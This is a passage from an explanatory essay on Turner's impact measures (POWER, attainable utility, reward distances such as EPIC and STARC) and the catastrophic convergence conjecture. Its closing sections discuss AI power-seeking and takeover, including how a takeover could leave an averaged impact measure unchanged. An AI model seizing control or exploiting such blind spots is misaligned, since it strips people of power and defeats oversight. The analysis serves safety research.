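With a hundred outcomes, one of them pebbles, POWER starts at 100/101, or about 0.9901. The disappearance lowers it to 0.99, a fall of roughly 0.0001, and 1 goal in 100 loses, by an average of 1/101. In the replacement, POWER stays at 0.9901, while 1 goal in 101 loses and 1 in 101 gains, each by an average of 1/102. The collapse still lowers POWER to 0.5, and 99 goals in 100 lose, by an average of about 0.495.

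The disappearance is a narrow event that affects 1% of goals, while the collapse is a general one that affects 99%. The pebbles-only goal still goes from 1 to 0 in the disappearance, a loss about ten thousand times the fall in POWER, so someone who measured only POWER would conclude that almost nothing had happened.

POWER reacts so little partly because the random goals in the average are easy to satisfy. When a goal has a hundred random rewards, its best and second-best outcomes are nearly equal, so losing the best one hardly matters. Many narrow losses can therefore occur before POWER falls much. Suppose the hundred outcomes vanish one by one until a single one is left. When n outcomes remain, losing the next one lowers POWER by 1/(n(n + 1)). After ninety have gone, POWER is still 10/11, or about 0.91. The final loss, from two outcomes to one, takes it from 2/3 to 1/2, which is about a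 third of the whole decline. Yet each of the first ninety losses was disastrous for any goal that only the lost outcome could satisfy.

The results also depend on how one divides the world into outcomes. In the version with four outcomes, suppose that red pebbles and grey pebbles count separately, each with its own random reward. There are then five outcomes, and the disappearance removes two of them. POWER drops from 5/6 to 3/4, and two goals in five lose. The same event now looks more general. Anyone comparing real events this way has to decide how finely to describe them, because the formula does not determine that.

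### The missing formula for value impact

There appears to be no published formula for value impact. Turner's definition is in words, and his later mathematics is about POWER. The nearest published quantity is in Turner's dissertation, where he defines the attainable utility distance between two states. For each goal, take the difference in attainable utility between the states, drop the minus sign if there is one, and average the results over all goals. (The penalty that an AUP agent pays is an estimate of this distance.)

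The distance uses absolute values, so gains and losses can't cancel. Turner proves that it is at least as large as the change in average attainable utility. In the four-outcome example, with the distance rescaled in the same way as POWER, it is 0.05 for the disappearance and 0.3 for the collapse. These equal the falls in POWER because no goal gains from either event. For the replacement, the distance is about 0.067, because a fifth of goals lose 1/6 on average, another fifth gain as much, and the distance includes both.

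The distance therefore detects the replacement, which POWER misses completely. But it doesn't measure value impact, because it gives one number for the whole event, while value impact depends on the agent. An agent that wants only the garden suffers none when the pebbles change. Gains to agents that like obsidian also increase the distance, so it is larger for the replacement than for the disappearance, even though the disappearance is worse overall.

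Subtracting the fall in POWER from the distance does not measure value impact either. This difference is 0 for the disappearance, which is a textbook value impact. The difference measures only how much gains and losses offset each other.

The definition requires measuring how much this agent's goal has lost and how many other goals have lost too. For an agent that wants only pebbles, with a hundred outcomes, the loss is 1 in both cases, and the share of goals that lose is 1% in the disappearance and 99% in the collapse. The average change across goals could replace this share, but the two don't always agree. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which moving to a state with more POWER is a detour for most goals. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals with a lot to gain can outweigh many with a little to lose.

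### Taking "impact = value impact + objective impact" as arithmetic

In his first account of the distinction, Turner uses the slogan "impact = value impact + objective impact" but gives no units for either part. The obvious way to calculate them is to treat the objective part as the average change over all goals, which is the change in POWER, and the value part as the rest of the agent's own change.

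| Event | Own change, pebbles only | Average change | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disappearance | −1 | −0.05 | −0.95 |
| Replacement | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Collapse | −1 | −0.3 | −0.7 |

This looks right for the disappearance and the replacement, where all or nearly all of the loss counts as value impact. The result for the collapse is harder to accept, because 70% of the loss still counts as value impact even though the collapse harms three quarters of all goals and leaves the agent with no choices.

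Adding more outcomes doesn't solve the problem. With rewards like these, POWER always lies between 0.5 and 1, so no event can lower it by more than 0.5. If a goal's value falls from 1 to 0, at least half of the loss always counts as value impact, even when the agent dies. This contradicts Turner's judgment that the asteroid has objective impact on a Pebblehoarder on Earth.

The calculation also goes wrong for agents that lose nothing. Suppose an agent wants only the garden, the one outcome left after the collapse. Its score is 1 before and after, so its total change is zero. Since the average change is −0.3, the remainder must be +0.3. The calculation therefore gives the agent a positive value impact, although its best possibility hasn't changed. At most, the agent did better than others in its position.

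This also happens with ordinary goals. The remainder is each goal's change minus the average change, so the remainders must average zero across all goals. If some agents have negative value impacts, others must have positive ones. When the pebbles vanished, the quarter of goals that favoured them had an average remainder of −0.15 and the other three quarters had +0.05 each, even though nobody gained anything.

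The comparison also depends on the units of reward. If all of a goal's rewards are multiplied by ten, an agent with that goal makes the same choices, but losing the pebbles now lowers its value by 10 instead of 1, and the remainder changes from −0.95 to −9.95. Comparing one agent's change with an average over others therefore requires putting all the goals on a common scale first. The example keeps every reward between 0 and 1, but this scale is a convention that can't be discovered by observing the agents.

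The alternative of measuring each part separately and adding the results overstates the loss when either part alone would have been enough to ruin the agent. For example, suppose a robot cares only about pebbles it collects itself, and a fire destroys both the robot and the last pebbles. The robot's goal would have lost 1 if only the pebbles had burned, and the same amount if only the robot had burned. The separate losses add up to 2, although the most the goal could lose was 1.

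The slogan works best when an event has separable parts, as in Turner's example of a promotion. The employer could have given the money without the new job, or the job without the money, so one can ask what each would have been worth alone. Even then, the two values may not add up to the value of the promotion, since someone who is already rich may not care about the raise. It is therefore safer to treat the slogan as a reminder to look for both kinds of impact than as an equation.

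### Swapping pebbles and obsidian

The replacement does not change POWER, and two example goals show why. The first goal gives pebbles 0.9, obsidian 0.2, the garden 0.6, the workshop 0.5 and the harbour 0.1. An agent with this goal can get 0.9 before the replacement, from the pebbles, but at most 0.6 afterwards, from the garden, so it loses 0.3. The second goal swaps the rewards for pebbles and obsidian and keeps the others the same. An agent with this goal can get at most 0.6 before the replacement, from the garden, and 0.9 afterwards, from the obsidian, so it gains 0.3.

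Every goal that loses has a partner of this sort that gains the same amount, and applying the swap to the partner gives back the original goal. If both goals in each pair are equally likely, all the gains and losses cancel. They are equally likely under the uniform distribution, because swapping pebbles and obsidian leaves that distribution unchanged.

Turner and colleagues use the same device to prove theorems about "most" goals. They call any reshuffling of the rewards among the states a permutation, and they call the set of all goals made by reshuffling a given goal its orbit. A goal with four different rewards for four outcomes has an orbit of 24 goals. Six of those put the highest reward on pebbles, so the disappearance harms exactly a quarter of the orbit, whatever the four rewards are. Including obsidian makes five outcomes and an orbit of 120 goals. The replacement harms 24 of them,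 benefits 24 and leaves 72 unaffected.

Their theorem about POWER compares two states, A and B, where A offers more possibilities than B. Suppose A's possibilities include a copy of B's, meaning that swapping states in pairs turns B's set into part of A's. Then for any distribution of goals that gives B more POWER, the swapped distribution gives A more POWER. B can therefore never have more POWER under a majority of a distribution's permuted versions. The authors compare this to a vote among those versions, and they define "most" by the result. A distribution may consist of a single goal, so the argument also covers individual goals.

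At a junction, for example, the left road might lead only to pebbles, while the right road leads to a place from which the agent can go on to the garden, the workshop or the harbour. Both roads take equally long. If going left is best for some goal, swapping the rewards for pebbles and the garden makes going right best. Going right is therefore best for at least half of the orbit, and counting shows that it is best for 18 of the 24 permutations. With 99 outcomes on the right, it would be best for 99 in 100. Turner confirms in the dissertation that the tendency grows with the amount of power at stake.

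The disappearance and the collapse don't need any swapping. Each leaves only a subset of what was there before, so no goal can gain, and POWER cannot rise under any distribution. The verdict depends on weighing some goals against others only when one thing is exchanged for another, as in the replacement.

The original theorems assume that agents act optimally and can observe everything relevant about their environment. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) relax both assumptions and show that many ways of making decisions produce power-seeking tendencies if the decision-making is retargetable. Roughly, this means that changing a setting, such as which outcomes the agent prefers, redirects the agent's choices accordingly. The result matters more for claims about how AI systems will behave than for measuring impact, since attainable utility already refers to the best plan an agent could follow.

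### Which goals go into the average

"Most goals" in these theorems means most of the permuted versions of a goal, with each version counted once. It doesn't mean most of the goals that people hold or that engineers would give to a machine. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some versions may be more likely than others in practice. For instance, the score in the video game Pac-Man follows a simple rule, but a random reshuffling of it over all the positions in the game would look like noise, and no designer would write it down. On the Pebblehoarders' planet, plenty of robots want pebbles and perhaps none wants obsidian. The swapped goals still exist mathematically, but if no robot there has them, the replacement helps no one to offset the harm to the robots that want pebbles.

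The choice of distribution over goals affects the sizes of the losses even when the distribution treats every outcome alike. Suppose that each goal gives a reward of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, and that every outcome is equally likely to be the rewarded one. With four outcomes, POWER starts at 1. The disappearance lowers it to 0.75 and the collapse to 0.25. The same proportions of goals lose as before, but each of them loses its entire reward because no other outcome has any value for it. For an agent that wants only pebbles, the additive calculation now assigns 0.75 of the loss in the collapse to the average change and 0.25 to the remainder, compared with 0.3 and 0.7 under uniform rewards. The split changes only because the same agent is being compared with a different distribution of goals.

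At the other extreme, the distribution contains only the goal of having pebbles. POWER then falls from 1 to 0 in all three events, and the difference between value impact and objective impact disappears. The paper on POWER makes the same point about a dead-end state. If the only goal in the distribution is to be in that state, the dead end has the highest possible POWER. This is why the paper proves results that hold for most distributions.

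Real populations probably fall somewhere in between. Turner proves that the POWER of a mixture of two goal distributions is the weighted average of their separate POWER values. We can therefore calculate how each of the three events affects POWER as the share of agents that want only pebbles increases, with the other agents' goals drawn from the uniform distribution.

| Share that wants only pebbles | Fall in POWER, disappearance | Fall in POWER, replacement | Fall in POWER, collapse |
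|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.145 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.525 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If one agent in ten is devoted to pebbles, the collapse is still more than twice as bad as either of the other events. If half of them are, losing the pebbles is nearly as bad for the population as losing everything but the garden.

Small errors in the distribution have a limited effect on POWER. Turner shows that when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of a state under two distributions differs by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of goals. If two researchers never disagree by more than one percentage point about how common any set of goals is, their figures for the POWER of a state will agree to within 0.01. Even that may be too coarse for a narrow event. With a hundred outcomes, the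 disappearance lowered POWER by only 0.0001, so a disagreement of one percentage point over how many agents want only pebbles could change POWER by more than the disappearance did.

The change in POWER also depends on how the rewards for different outcomes are related. In the example, a goal's reward for pebbles was independent of its reward for the garden. Suppose instead that every goal gives the two the same reward, perhaps because all the agents want is somewhere quiet to sit. The four outcomes then behave like three, and POWER starts at 0.75. It stays at 0.75 when the pebbles vanish, because any agent in the distribution who liked the pebbles can go to the garden and be just as well off. A robot that wants pebbles and has no use for a garden would still lose everything, but its goal isn't in the distribution, so the average doesn't include its loss.

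## Which goals count as similar, and where the line falls

Turner's definitions leave open how many goals an event has to harm before its impact counts as objective. A reader of *Value Impact* pointed out that the post gave no general way to tell the two kinds of impact apart, and wasn't sure that a robust distinction existed. Turner took the reader to be asking about events that matter to about half of all agents, a tenth, or one in ten thousand. He replied that any natural event affects either a very low or a very high percentage of agents, so he declined to draw an exact line and said the answer should be obvious most of the time.

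The exception he allowed was deliberately absurd. Suppose each agent's goal is written in code, and something shuts down only the agents whose code starts with a 0. If the codes are random strings of 0s and 1s, half of all agents lose everything, although their goals have nothing in common except that first digit.

### Events that harm a middling share of goals

Turner doesn't argue for the claim in his reply, but his account of objective impact suggests an argument. An event harms a goal by taking away something the goal depends on. Life, money and freedom of movement serve nearly every goal, while pebbles or a rare fern serve only a few. If everything people depend on served either nearly every goal or only a few, a single loss could harm a moderate share of goals only through a trick like the one with the codes.

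Turner's claim would be false in some worlds. One example is a maze with two one-way doors and half of the possible destinations behind each, where the left door jams before the agent has gone through either. If the agent is equally likely to want any destination, the jam harms half of all goals, and it has nothing to do with how any goal is written. Turner's claim can therefore only be about how our world happens to be laid out.

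In our world too, a single event can harm some goals much more than others. Suppose a woman loses her hearing. If she lives for playing in a string quartet, she loses almost everything. If she wants long conversations with her friends, she loses a good deal, though she and they could learn to sign. If she wants to grow prize dahlias, she loses very little, though she still can't hear a car coming when she crosses the road. The losses range from slight to nearly total, with no obvious gap at which to draw the line.

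How many goals an event harms also depends on how large a loss must be to count. Suppose the maze has a hundred outcomes, fifty behind each door, and each goal assigns them independent random rewards between 0 and 1. When the left door jams, half of all goals lose their highest-reward outcome. Their average loss is only about 0.02, because the best outcome behind the other door is nearly as good. If only losses above 0.1 count, the jammed door harms about 1 goal in 400. But if each goal rewards only one outcome, half of all goals lose all their reward.

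Events can also be sorted by how evenly they affect different goals, but this can't replace counting the goals they harm. In the discussion of *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, a post written in response to Turner's series, its author says that a policy should help or hurt all values equally compared with doing nothing. If a share p of goals lose 1 and the rest lose nothing, the variance of the losses is p(1 − p). This is 0.0099 whether an event ruins 1% of goals or 99%, so the variance doesn't distinguish the vanished pebbles from the asteroid. It is highest, at 0.25, for the jammed door, which ruins half of all goals.

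Value impact and objective impact are probably best treated as two ends of a scale. Turner may well be right that most events people want to classify lie near one end or the other, but he offers no survey of events to support this. For a loss such as deafness, saying which goals it harms and by how much is more informative than choosing a label.

### A PhD place, a voucher and some cash

One commenter on *Value Impact* described getting into a PhD programme at the University of California, Berkeley. It had felt like a big deal, but the commenter didn't value being a Berkeley student for its own sake. The university pays its doctoral students, which would help almost anyone to some extent, but the commenter mainly valued the chance to learn more about AI alignment and to spend time with friends, and friends of friends, in the San Francisco Bay Area. Admission didn't guarantee either of these,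 and not everybody would have wanted them. The commenter compared admission to a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for GameStop, a chain of video game shops.

The definitions don't restrict value impact to ends or objective impact to means, though these cases seem to fit neither kind if one assumes they do. The voucher is only a means, but it serves a narrow range of goals, so receiving it is mainly a value impact. The same goes for the contacts and the teaching at Berkeley. The commenter had to work for the benefits, but that doesn't matter because attainable utility assumes the best available plan, which includes the work.

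The voucher helps anyone who can use the goods, give them away or resell them. It helps somebody who plays video games, and also a father who hates them but has a daughter with a birthday coming up. It helps a person who wants money for the dentist too, because she can sell a console even though she can't transfer the voucher. If she can resell a $100 console for $70, the voucher is worth up to $70 to almost anyone nearby, less the trouble of selling, and only the remaining $30 or so depends on wanting what the shop sells. If a rule also prevented resale, the voucher would help fewer people.

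The place at Berkeley can help people who want opposite things. A student who hopes to prove that an approach to alignment works and a rival who hopes to refute it would both gain from the same library and supervisors.

Cash is hard to classify because its importance depends on context. Turner agreed with this when a reader imagined Pebblehoarders who trade only in pebbles. Dollars would be as little use to them as the voucher would be in a town without a GameStop.

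The reader's imagined economy also changes the classification of Turner's first case. If pebbles are the local money, turning them all into obsidian wipes out everybody's savings. Even a stranded human who doesn't care about pebbles could no longer buy food. The event would be an objective impact on everyone who has to trade on Pebblia, and a further value impact on the Pebblehoarders, who love pebbles for their own sake.

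### Goals that not even an asteroid can harm

Even the most general disaster leaves some possible goals unharmed. One reason Turner set aside agents that are indifferent between all outcomes was that their goals have "low measure under reasonable distributions". The measure of a set of goals is the probability that a goal drawn at random from the distribution belongs to the set.

If a goal's rewards are independent random numbers from a continuous range, the probability of complete indifference is zero, because the chance that any two rewards are exactly equal is zero. Near-indifference has a small but nonzero probability. When n rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance that all of them lie within a distance d of each other is n × dⁿ⁻¹ − (n − 1) × dⁿ. With ten outcomes and d = 0.1, this is about 1 in 110 million.

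Other goals are unharmed because the disaster fulfills them. An agent that wants a large crater where its town used to be isn't indifferent and might be very active, so Turner's other reason, that indifferent agents wouldn't do much, doesn't apply to it. Such goals also aren't always as rare as indifference. In the collapse from a hundred outcomes to one, 1 goal in 100 lost nothing. Adding more outcomes makes this share smaller, but it never reaches zero.

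"Low measure" also depends on the distribution, as adamShimi notes in a forum comment collected in *All of adamShimi's Comments + Replies*. Any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so one can choose a distribution over reward functions whose optimal policies show no tendency to seek power. One could likewise fill a distribution with goals that favour craters, and the asteroid would then be good for most agents in it.

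Turner uses the word "reasonable" to exclude such distributions, but his phrase alone doesn't define which ones are reasonable. His later theorems about reshuffled goals don't settle this, because they don't show which goals people or machines have. For people, ordinary observation is better evidence, since very few would be content to see an asteroid hit their town.

### What similar goals have in common

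Value impact is supposed to affect only goals much like the agent's own. "Much like" can't refer to what the goals are about. Suppose three agents live beside a beach covered in pebbles. The hoarder wants the pebbles in heaps. The mosaic maker wants to set them in plaster and doesn't otherwise care about them. The hater wants there to be no pebbles, but it can at best clear a small stretch of beach by hand.

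| Outcome | Hoarder | Mosaic maker | Hater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebbles in heaps | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pebbles in a mosaic | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A stretch of beach cleared by hand | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No pebbles anywhere | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At first the agents can bring about any of the first three outcomes. Then every pebble vanishes, and only the fourth is possible. The hoarder and the mosaic maker both fall from 1 to 0, while the hater rises from 0.4 to 1. The event therefore has opposite effects on the hoarder and the hater, though both have goals about pebbles, and it harms the mosaic maker as much as the hoarder, though the mosaic maker's goal is about pictures.

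The two agents would both lose if the pebbles vanished, and both would give something up to prevent it. That doesn't make them allies in general. Every pebble in the plaster is one fewer for the heap, so they would quarrel over the last bucketful.

For the definition to work, two goals must count as similar when their best possibilities run through the same futures, whatever the goals are about. The agents can still spend most of their time in different states. Suppose the pebbles come from a quarry one step away, and each agent goes there and then stays permanently at its heap or mosaic. With γ at 0.9, the hoarder's best possibility has 1 discounted visit to the start, 0.9 to the quarry and 8.1 to the heap. The mosaic maker's has the same numbers, with the mosaic in place of the heap. The states they share account for less than a fifth of each total, but closing the quarry cuts the discounted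 visits each agent can make to its heap or mosaic from 8.1 to 0, because neither has a good way around it.

The mosaic maker would lose less than the hoarder if she had a substitute, such as a box of glass tiles that would make a picture worth 0.9 to her instead of 1. She would then lose only a tenth of what the hoarder loses. Her goal would be the same as before, so similarity in this sense depends on the agents' circumstances as well as their goals. It also depends on the event, since a ban on plaster would stop the mosaic maker but not affect the hoarder.

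This reading could easily become circular. If "goals like yours" just meant the goals that an event harms, every event would harm only goals like yours, and the asteroid would count as a value impact. To avoid this, we have to add that the harmed goals are a small share of all goals. Similarity therefore can't settle where the line falls, because we need a standard for "small" before we can classify any event.

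### Published distances between goals

Researchers have defined several distances between reward functions, mostly to check whether a reward function learned from human data is close to the intended one. Subtracting one function's rewards from the other's doesn't work. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) explain in *STARC* that multiplying every reward by a large constant changes the numbers a lot but doesn't change any preference between plans. Conversely, a very faint liking and an equally faint dislike are numerically close but rank all plans in opposite orders.

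These distances are usually meant to limit regret, which is how much less of one goal is achieved when an agent acts on another goal instead. Value impact concerns the loss when an agent keeps its own goal but an event changes what it can achieve. The same event can harm two goals even when acting on one would serve the other badly, as with the hoarder and the mosaic maker.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It ignores multiplication by a positive constant and potential shaping, which gives each state s a number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a long course of action these additions cancel except for a term that depends on the starting state, so they never change which plans are best. EPIC removes any shaping, then finds the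 correlation ρ between the two rewards across a chosen distribution of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for exactly opposed ones.

When rewards depend only on the state, as in the beach example, this amounts to correlating two columns of the table. With equal weight on the four outcomes, the hoarder is 0.82 from the mosaic maker and 0.86 from the hater. These distances are almost the same, even though the mosaic maker is ruined when the pebbles disappear and the hater is delighted.

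Gleave and his co-authors give an example that shows where shared losses stop. A user prefers A to B and B to C, but a system learns to prefer A, then C, then B. Both goals recommend A as long as it is available. If A becomes unreachable, the system goes to C, the outcome the user likes least. Putting numbers on the example brings out how little the distance reveals about the loss of A itself:

| Goal | A | B | C | Loss when A goes | EPIC distance from the user |
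|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Swaps B and C | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| Same order, weak second choice | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.42 |

The goal further from the user's loses exactly as much as the user does, while the nearer goal, which ranks the outcomes in the same order as the user does, loses nine times as much.

Two goals at an EPIC distance of zero share losses in one common kind of case. If an event changes what the agent can do but leaves it in the same state, the shaping term is the same before and after, so the two losses are equal up to scale. If the event moves the agent to a different state, the shaping term may change, and the changes in attainable utility may then differ between the two goals.

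A small EPIC distance guarantees much less than a distance of zero. Suppose two goals assign rewards to a thousand equally weighted outcomes. Both give 0.5 to 500 of them and 0 to another 499. The last outcome is pebbles, which gets 1 under the first goal and 0 under the second. The EPIC distance between the goals is only about 0.06. Yet if the pebbles vanish, the best available reward falls from 1 to 0.5 under the first goal and stays at 0.5 under the second.

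Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, but their bound includes a factor K, which grows when optimal agents spend their time on transitions that the comparison gives little weight. Here the first agent would stay with the pebbles for good, and they carry a thousandth of the weight, so K is at least 1,000. The bound then allows hundreds of times more regret than the agent could suffer. Any narrow loss raises this problem, because it is a loss of something that a broad comparison gives little weight.

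Three years later, Skalse, Gleave and colleagues defined STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances between rewards. Each STARC distance is specific to an environment. It is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in that environment the same way, which means that they differ only by scaling, shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible results while keeping the action's expected reward the same.

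STARC has stronger guarantees than EPIC within its environment. Skalse and colleagues prove both an upper and a lower bound on worst-case regret, and show that any other distance with both bounds differs from theirs by at most constant factors. EPIC, they show, provides neither bound for regret as they define it. Gleave's earlier paper explains why no distance can give a lower bound in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the agent does, all policies do equally well, so there is no regret however different the goals are.

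Tying the distance to one environment is a drawback for judging value impact, because the event being judged changes the environment. Suppose a machine gives out a pebble or a flower on each turn, with equal chances. One person values a pebble at 1 and a flower at 0, and another values each at 0.5. Both expect 0.5 per turn, so they rank every plan alike and their STARC distance is zero. Then the pebbles run out and the machine gives only flowers. The first person now gets nothing, while the second still gets 0.5. EPIC, which doesn't depend on the machine's odds, puts these goals 0.5 apart if the pebble, the flower and walking away have equal weight.

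*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) introduces a later distance, SRRD, and proves that it bounds the regret from following another goal's optimal policy, so it too measures how much is lost by acting on the wrong goal. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) uses several distances. One is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies in a given environment. It would be zero between any two of the three goals in the A, B and C table, although one of them loses nine times as much as the others when A disappears. Another ignores differences between rewards in situations that no policy can reach, but an event may make one of those situations the only one left. For example, before the pebbles vanish, that distance ignores how the hater values a world without them.

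## Value-specific catastrophes and the fragility of human values

Few people would mind much if all the pebbles in the world vanished. TurnTrout (2020) argues in *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* that, for the most part, there is no narrow thing whose loss would ruin almost everything human beings care about while leaving their abilities intact.

In his terms, an event is a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. A value-specific catastrophe destroys the ability to achieve one narrow kind of goal. An objective catastrophe destroys many agents' ability to get what they want, whatever their goals are. These two kinds are the extreme cases of value impact and objective impact. Losing $100 has objective impact, but for most people it isn't a catastrophe.

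Turner's example of an objective catastrophe is a meteor hitting the Earth. Before it hits, people, AI systems and trout can all survive and look at blue things. People and AI systems can also build red cubes and promote human values, which trout can't. Afterwards, none of them can do any of this. The definition doesn't require the agents to exist. Turner notes that breaking an empty fish tank still destroys a fish's ability to live there.

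Value-specific catastrophes are easy to invent, since any event is a catastrophe for some possible goal. Suppose an agent finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoelace. The first person to tie one permanently destroys all value for that agent. In another of Turner's examples, all possible value disappears if people lose even one game of Go to an AI. AI has been beating the best human players since 2016, but people can still pursue ordinary goals such as raising children and growing food.

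TurnTrout calls such goals silly and adds that in most finite models, most reward functions offer several ways to accumulate reward. This was true in the earlier example with a hundred outcomes, where losing its favourite outcome lowered a goal's attainable value by only about 0.01 on average. But we can't draw conclusions about people from random goals, and he gives other reasons for his view of human values.

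### Two kinds of fragility

Alignment researchers often describe human values as fragile, meaning that leaving just one out of a mind's design can lose almost everything humans care about. TurnTrout quotes an illustration in which a mind has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time replaying a single highly optimised experience.

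Turner accepts that human values are complicated and fragile in this sense. He denies that human attainable utility is fragile too. An invented example with three futures separates the claims:

| Future | What people want | The same goal without boredom |
|---|---|---|
| A rich and varied life | 1 | 0.9 |
| A plainer varied life | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| One experience on repeat | 0 | 1 |

If a machine chooses according to the right-hand column, it picks the third future and people get 0 instead of 1. This loss is regret, which is what people lose when the machine acts on a slightly wrong goal. If people choose for themselves but an accident rules out the rich and varied life, they settle for the plainer one and lose 0.2. This loss is a fall in attainable utility.

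Turner thinks people's losses of the second kind are usually limited as long as they keep their power. "Given that we have power, we can make value", he writes. Much of what people care about seems to add up over time and space, so a disaster in one place doesn't stop anyone from improving things somewhere else. People also have many sources of value, and they often care more about the state of the universe than about its exact history. They don't seem to have preferences like the shoelace rule, where one violation anywhere spoils everything. If they did, learning that a particular thing once happened would partly ruin the whole universe for them forever, which he finds unrealistic.

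He thinks it follows that most human catastrophes are objective. If power is enough to create value, only an event that takes away power can destroy people's ability to get what they want. He hedges this conclusion with "it seems" and doesn't check it against a list of real disasters.

The argument works better for humanity as a whole than for individuals. A mother whose only child dies may keep her health, her job and her savings. Most of the goals she might have had are as achievable as before, but energy, time and competence can't restore what she cared about most. Other parents can still raise children, so humanity can go on producing this kind of value even though she can't. For the human on Pebblia, the asteroid that destroys the Earth comes close to a value-specific catastrophe. This case is rare only because nearly all humans live on Earth.

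Kaj Sotala went further in the comments on Turner's post, suggesting that many human values may not be so complicated after all, because they help people keep their attainable utility high. He mentioned self-determination theory, on which people have basic needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. All three could help people stay able to get what they want. Boredom could do the same, since someone who loops one experience forever isn't maintaining the ability to avoid disasters. Turner found this intriguing. He thought it plausible that evolution gave people rules of thumb that push them to keep or gain power, but he wasn't sure whether this made the values simple or only the pressures that had selected them. If Sotala is right, people's goals overlap heavily with power, which would help explain why an event that ruined those goals would usually also reduce people's power.

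### Trauma, past atrocities and the end of suffering

A possible counterexample is damage to people themselves. TurnTrout imagines a traumatic event that leaves humans unable to get what they want but doesn't affect anyone else, whether trout or AI. It looks like a value-specific catastrophe because only humans are harmed. TurnTrout replies that the traumatised people have also become worse at constructing red cubes, reliably looking at blue things and surviving, so their power has fallen. The trauma shows how delicate human minds are, and it would also have harmed a person with the same mind but quite different goals.

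This answer depends on how general the trauma is. An injury that left people as capable as before but unable to feel affection for anyone would be harder to classify. They would lose friendship, family life and much else, but they could still pursue other goals, such as building red cubes.

Martín Soto questioned the claim that no past event could ruin the universe for people. He thought it realistic that one could, given how bad people find extreme suffering and how much they regret events like the Holocaust. He agreed that past events count toward the same sum as any good people might still do, but wrote that the negative part may be so large that the future can hardly outweigh it.

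Suppose the best future still open to people is worth 100 and doing nothing is worth 0. They then learn of an atrocity in the distant past worth −30. The best possible total falls from 100 to 70, but the gap between the best plan and doing nothing is still 100, so people have as much reason to act as before. If the atrocity was worth −150, even the best future leaves a total of −50. If value adds up, as Turner points out, people can therefore improve things as much as before, but the total may not be positive. Whether such a past counts as a catastrophe depends on whether "getting what you want" refers to the ability to improve things or to the total.

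Andrew Sauer raised the opposite difficulty, that an objective catastrophe doesn't harm everything people care about. An asteroid that kills everybody also ends torture "quite smoothly", along with nearly every other evil that people want to prevent. An AI that wanted to hurt people would be far worse, and Sauer thought that using one word for both hid the difference. If a malicious AI were about to escape, releasing a boxed paperclip maximiser (an imaginary AI that wants only to make paperclips) would be the better choice, even though it would make catastrophe virtually certain. TurnTrout agreed, and compared "catastrophe" with "good", which people apply to many outcomes without meaning that each is the best possible.

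Sauer also suspected that the definition was really about who controls the future, and that by this standard even a friendly AI would cause a catastrophe by taking control. Turner disagreed, because an agent that helps you get what you want doesn't destroy your ability to get it. On this view, people can hand over a great deal of control and still be able to get what they want, as long as the agent keeps helping them.

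### Who loses in a takeover

Charlie Steiner accepted that most objective catastrophes are also human catastrophes, but pointed out that this doesn't make it safe to have an AI avoid only objective ones. A powerful agent with its own goal would still have an incentive to remove humans from power. In effect, it would do as much harm to people as it could without causing an objective catastrophe. TurnTrout replied that he wasn't proposing that an AI should optimise for "not an objective catastrophe". He found the concept useful for thinking, and left the design of a safeguard to his next post, on attainable utility preservation.

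Turner's story of a settlement illustrates Steiner's worry. You build a settlement, and Turner takes it over, fortifies it and hires goons to keep you out. He can now farm the land and sell its trade goods, but you can't. The river is polluted, so clean water is scarce for both of you. He could still leave and let you have what you want, but he writes, "Just because I can get you what you want, doesn't mean I will". The attainable utility of your goal is high from his position and low from yours.

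Swapping the two sets of goals wouldn't help you, because you would still be outside the walls. The seizure therefore has objective impact on you, and on him in the other direction. An AI that took control of the world would do the same to humanity. People would lose the means to raise children, build cathedrals or study beetles, and it would make little difference which they preferred. Even a human who loved making paperclips would be shut out of the factories. Only someone who wanted paperclips to exist, no matter who made them, would have reason to be pleased.

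A takeover fits Turner's definition of an objective catastrophe because billions of people lose their power. But it might not show up in a measure that covers agents in general and ignores which ones hold power. For example, with the four outcomes used earlier to illustrate POWER (the average attainable utility over many goals), people might at first be able to choose among all four while the AI is stuck with one. People's POWER would then be 0.8 and the AI's 0.5. The takeover would reverse these figures, leaving the average of the two at 0.65.

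### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner's general claim about AI, the catastrophic convergence conjecture, is that the optimal policies for unaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because of the incentive to seek power.

A policy is a way of acting, and an optimal policy achieves the goal as well as possible. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal and stays optimal as the agent cares more about the future (as γ rises towards 1). Turner calls a reward function aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what we want. The conjecture concerns how an AI's behaviour affects people, whatever the AI intends. It applies to agents in the real world or another complex environment with several agents, so an AI that plays noughts and crosses perfectly is not a counterexample. Turner considers only a single capable AI and leaves aside the wider effects of many people deploying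 such systems.

He derives the conjecture from two claims:

1. As long as people keep control over the future, humanity's long-term attainable utility stays reasonably high.
2. Realistically, AI agents have an incentive to take control from people only in order to gain power for their own goals.

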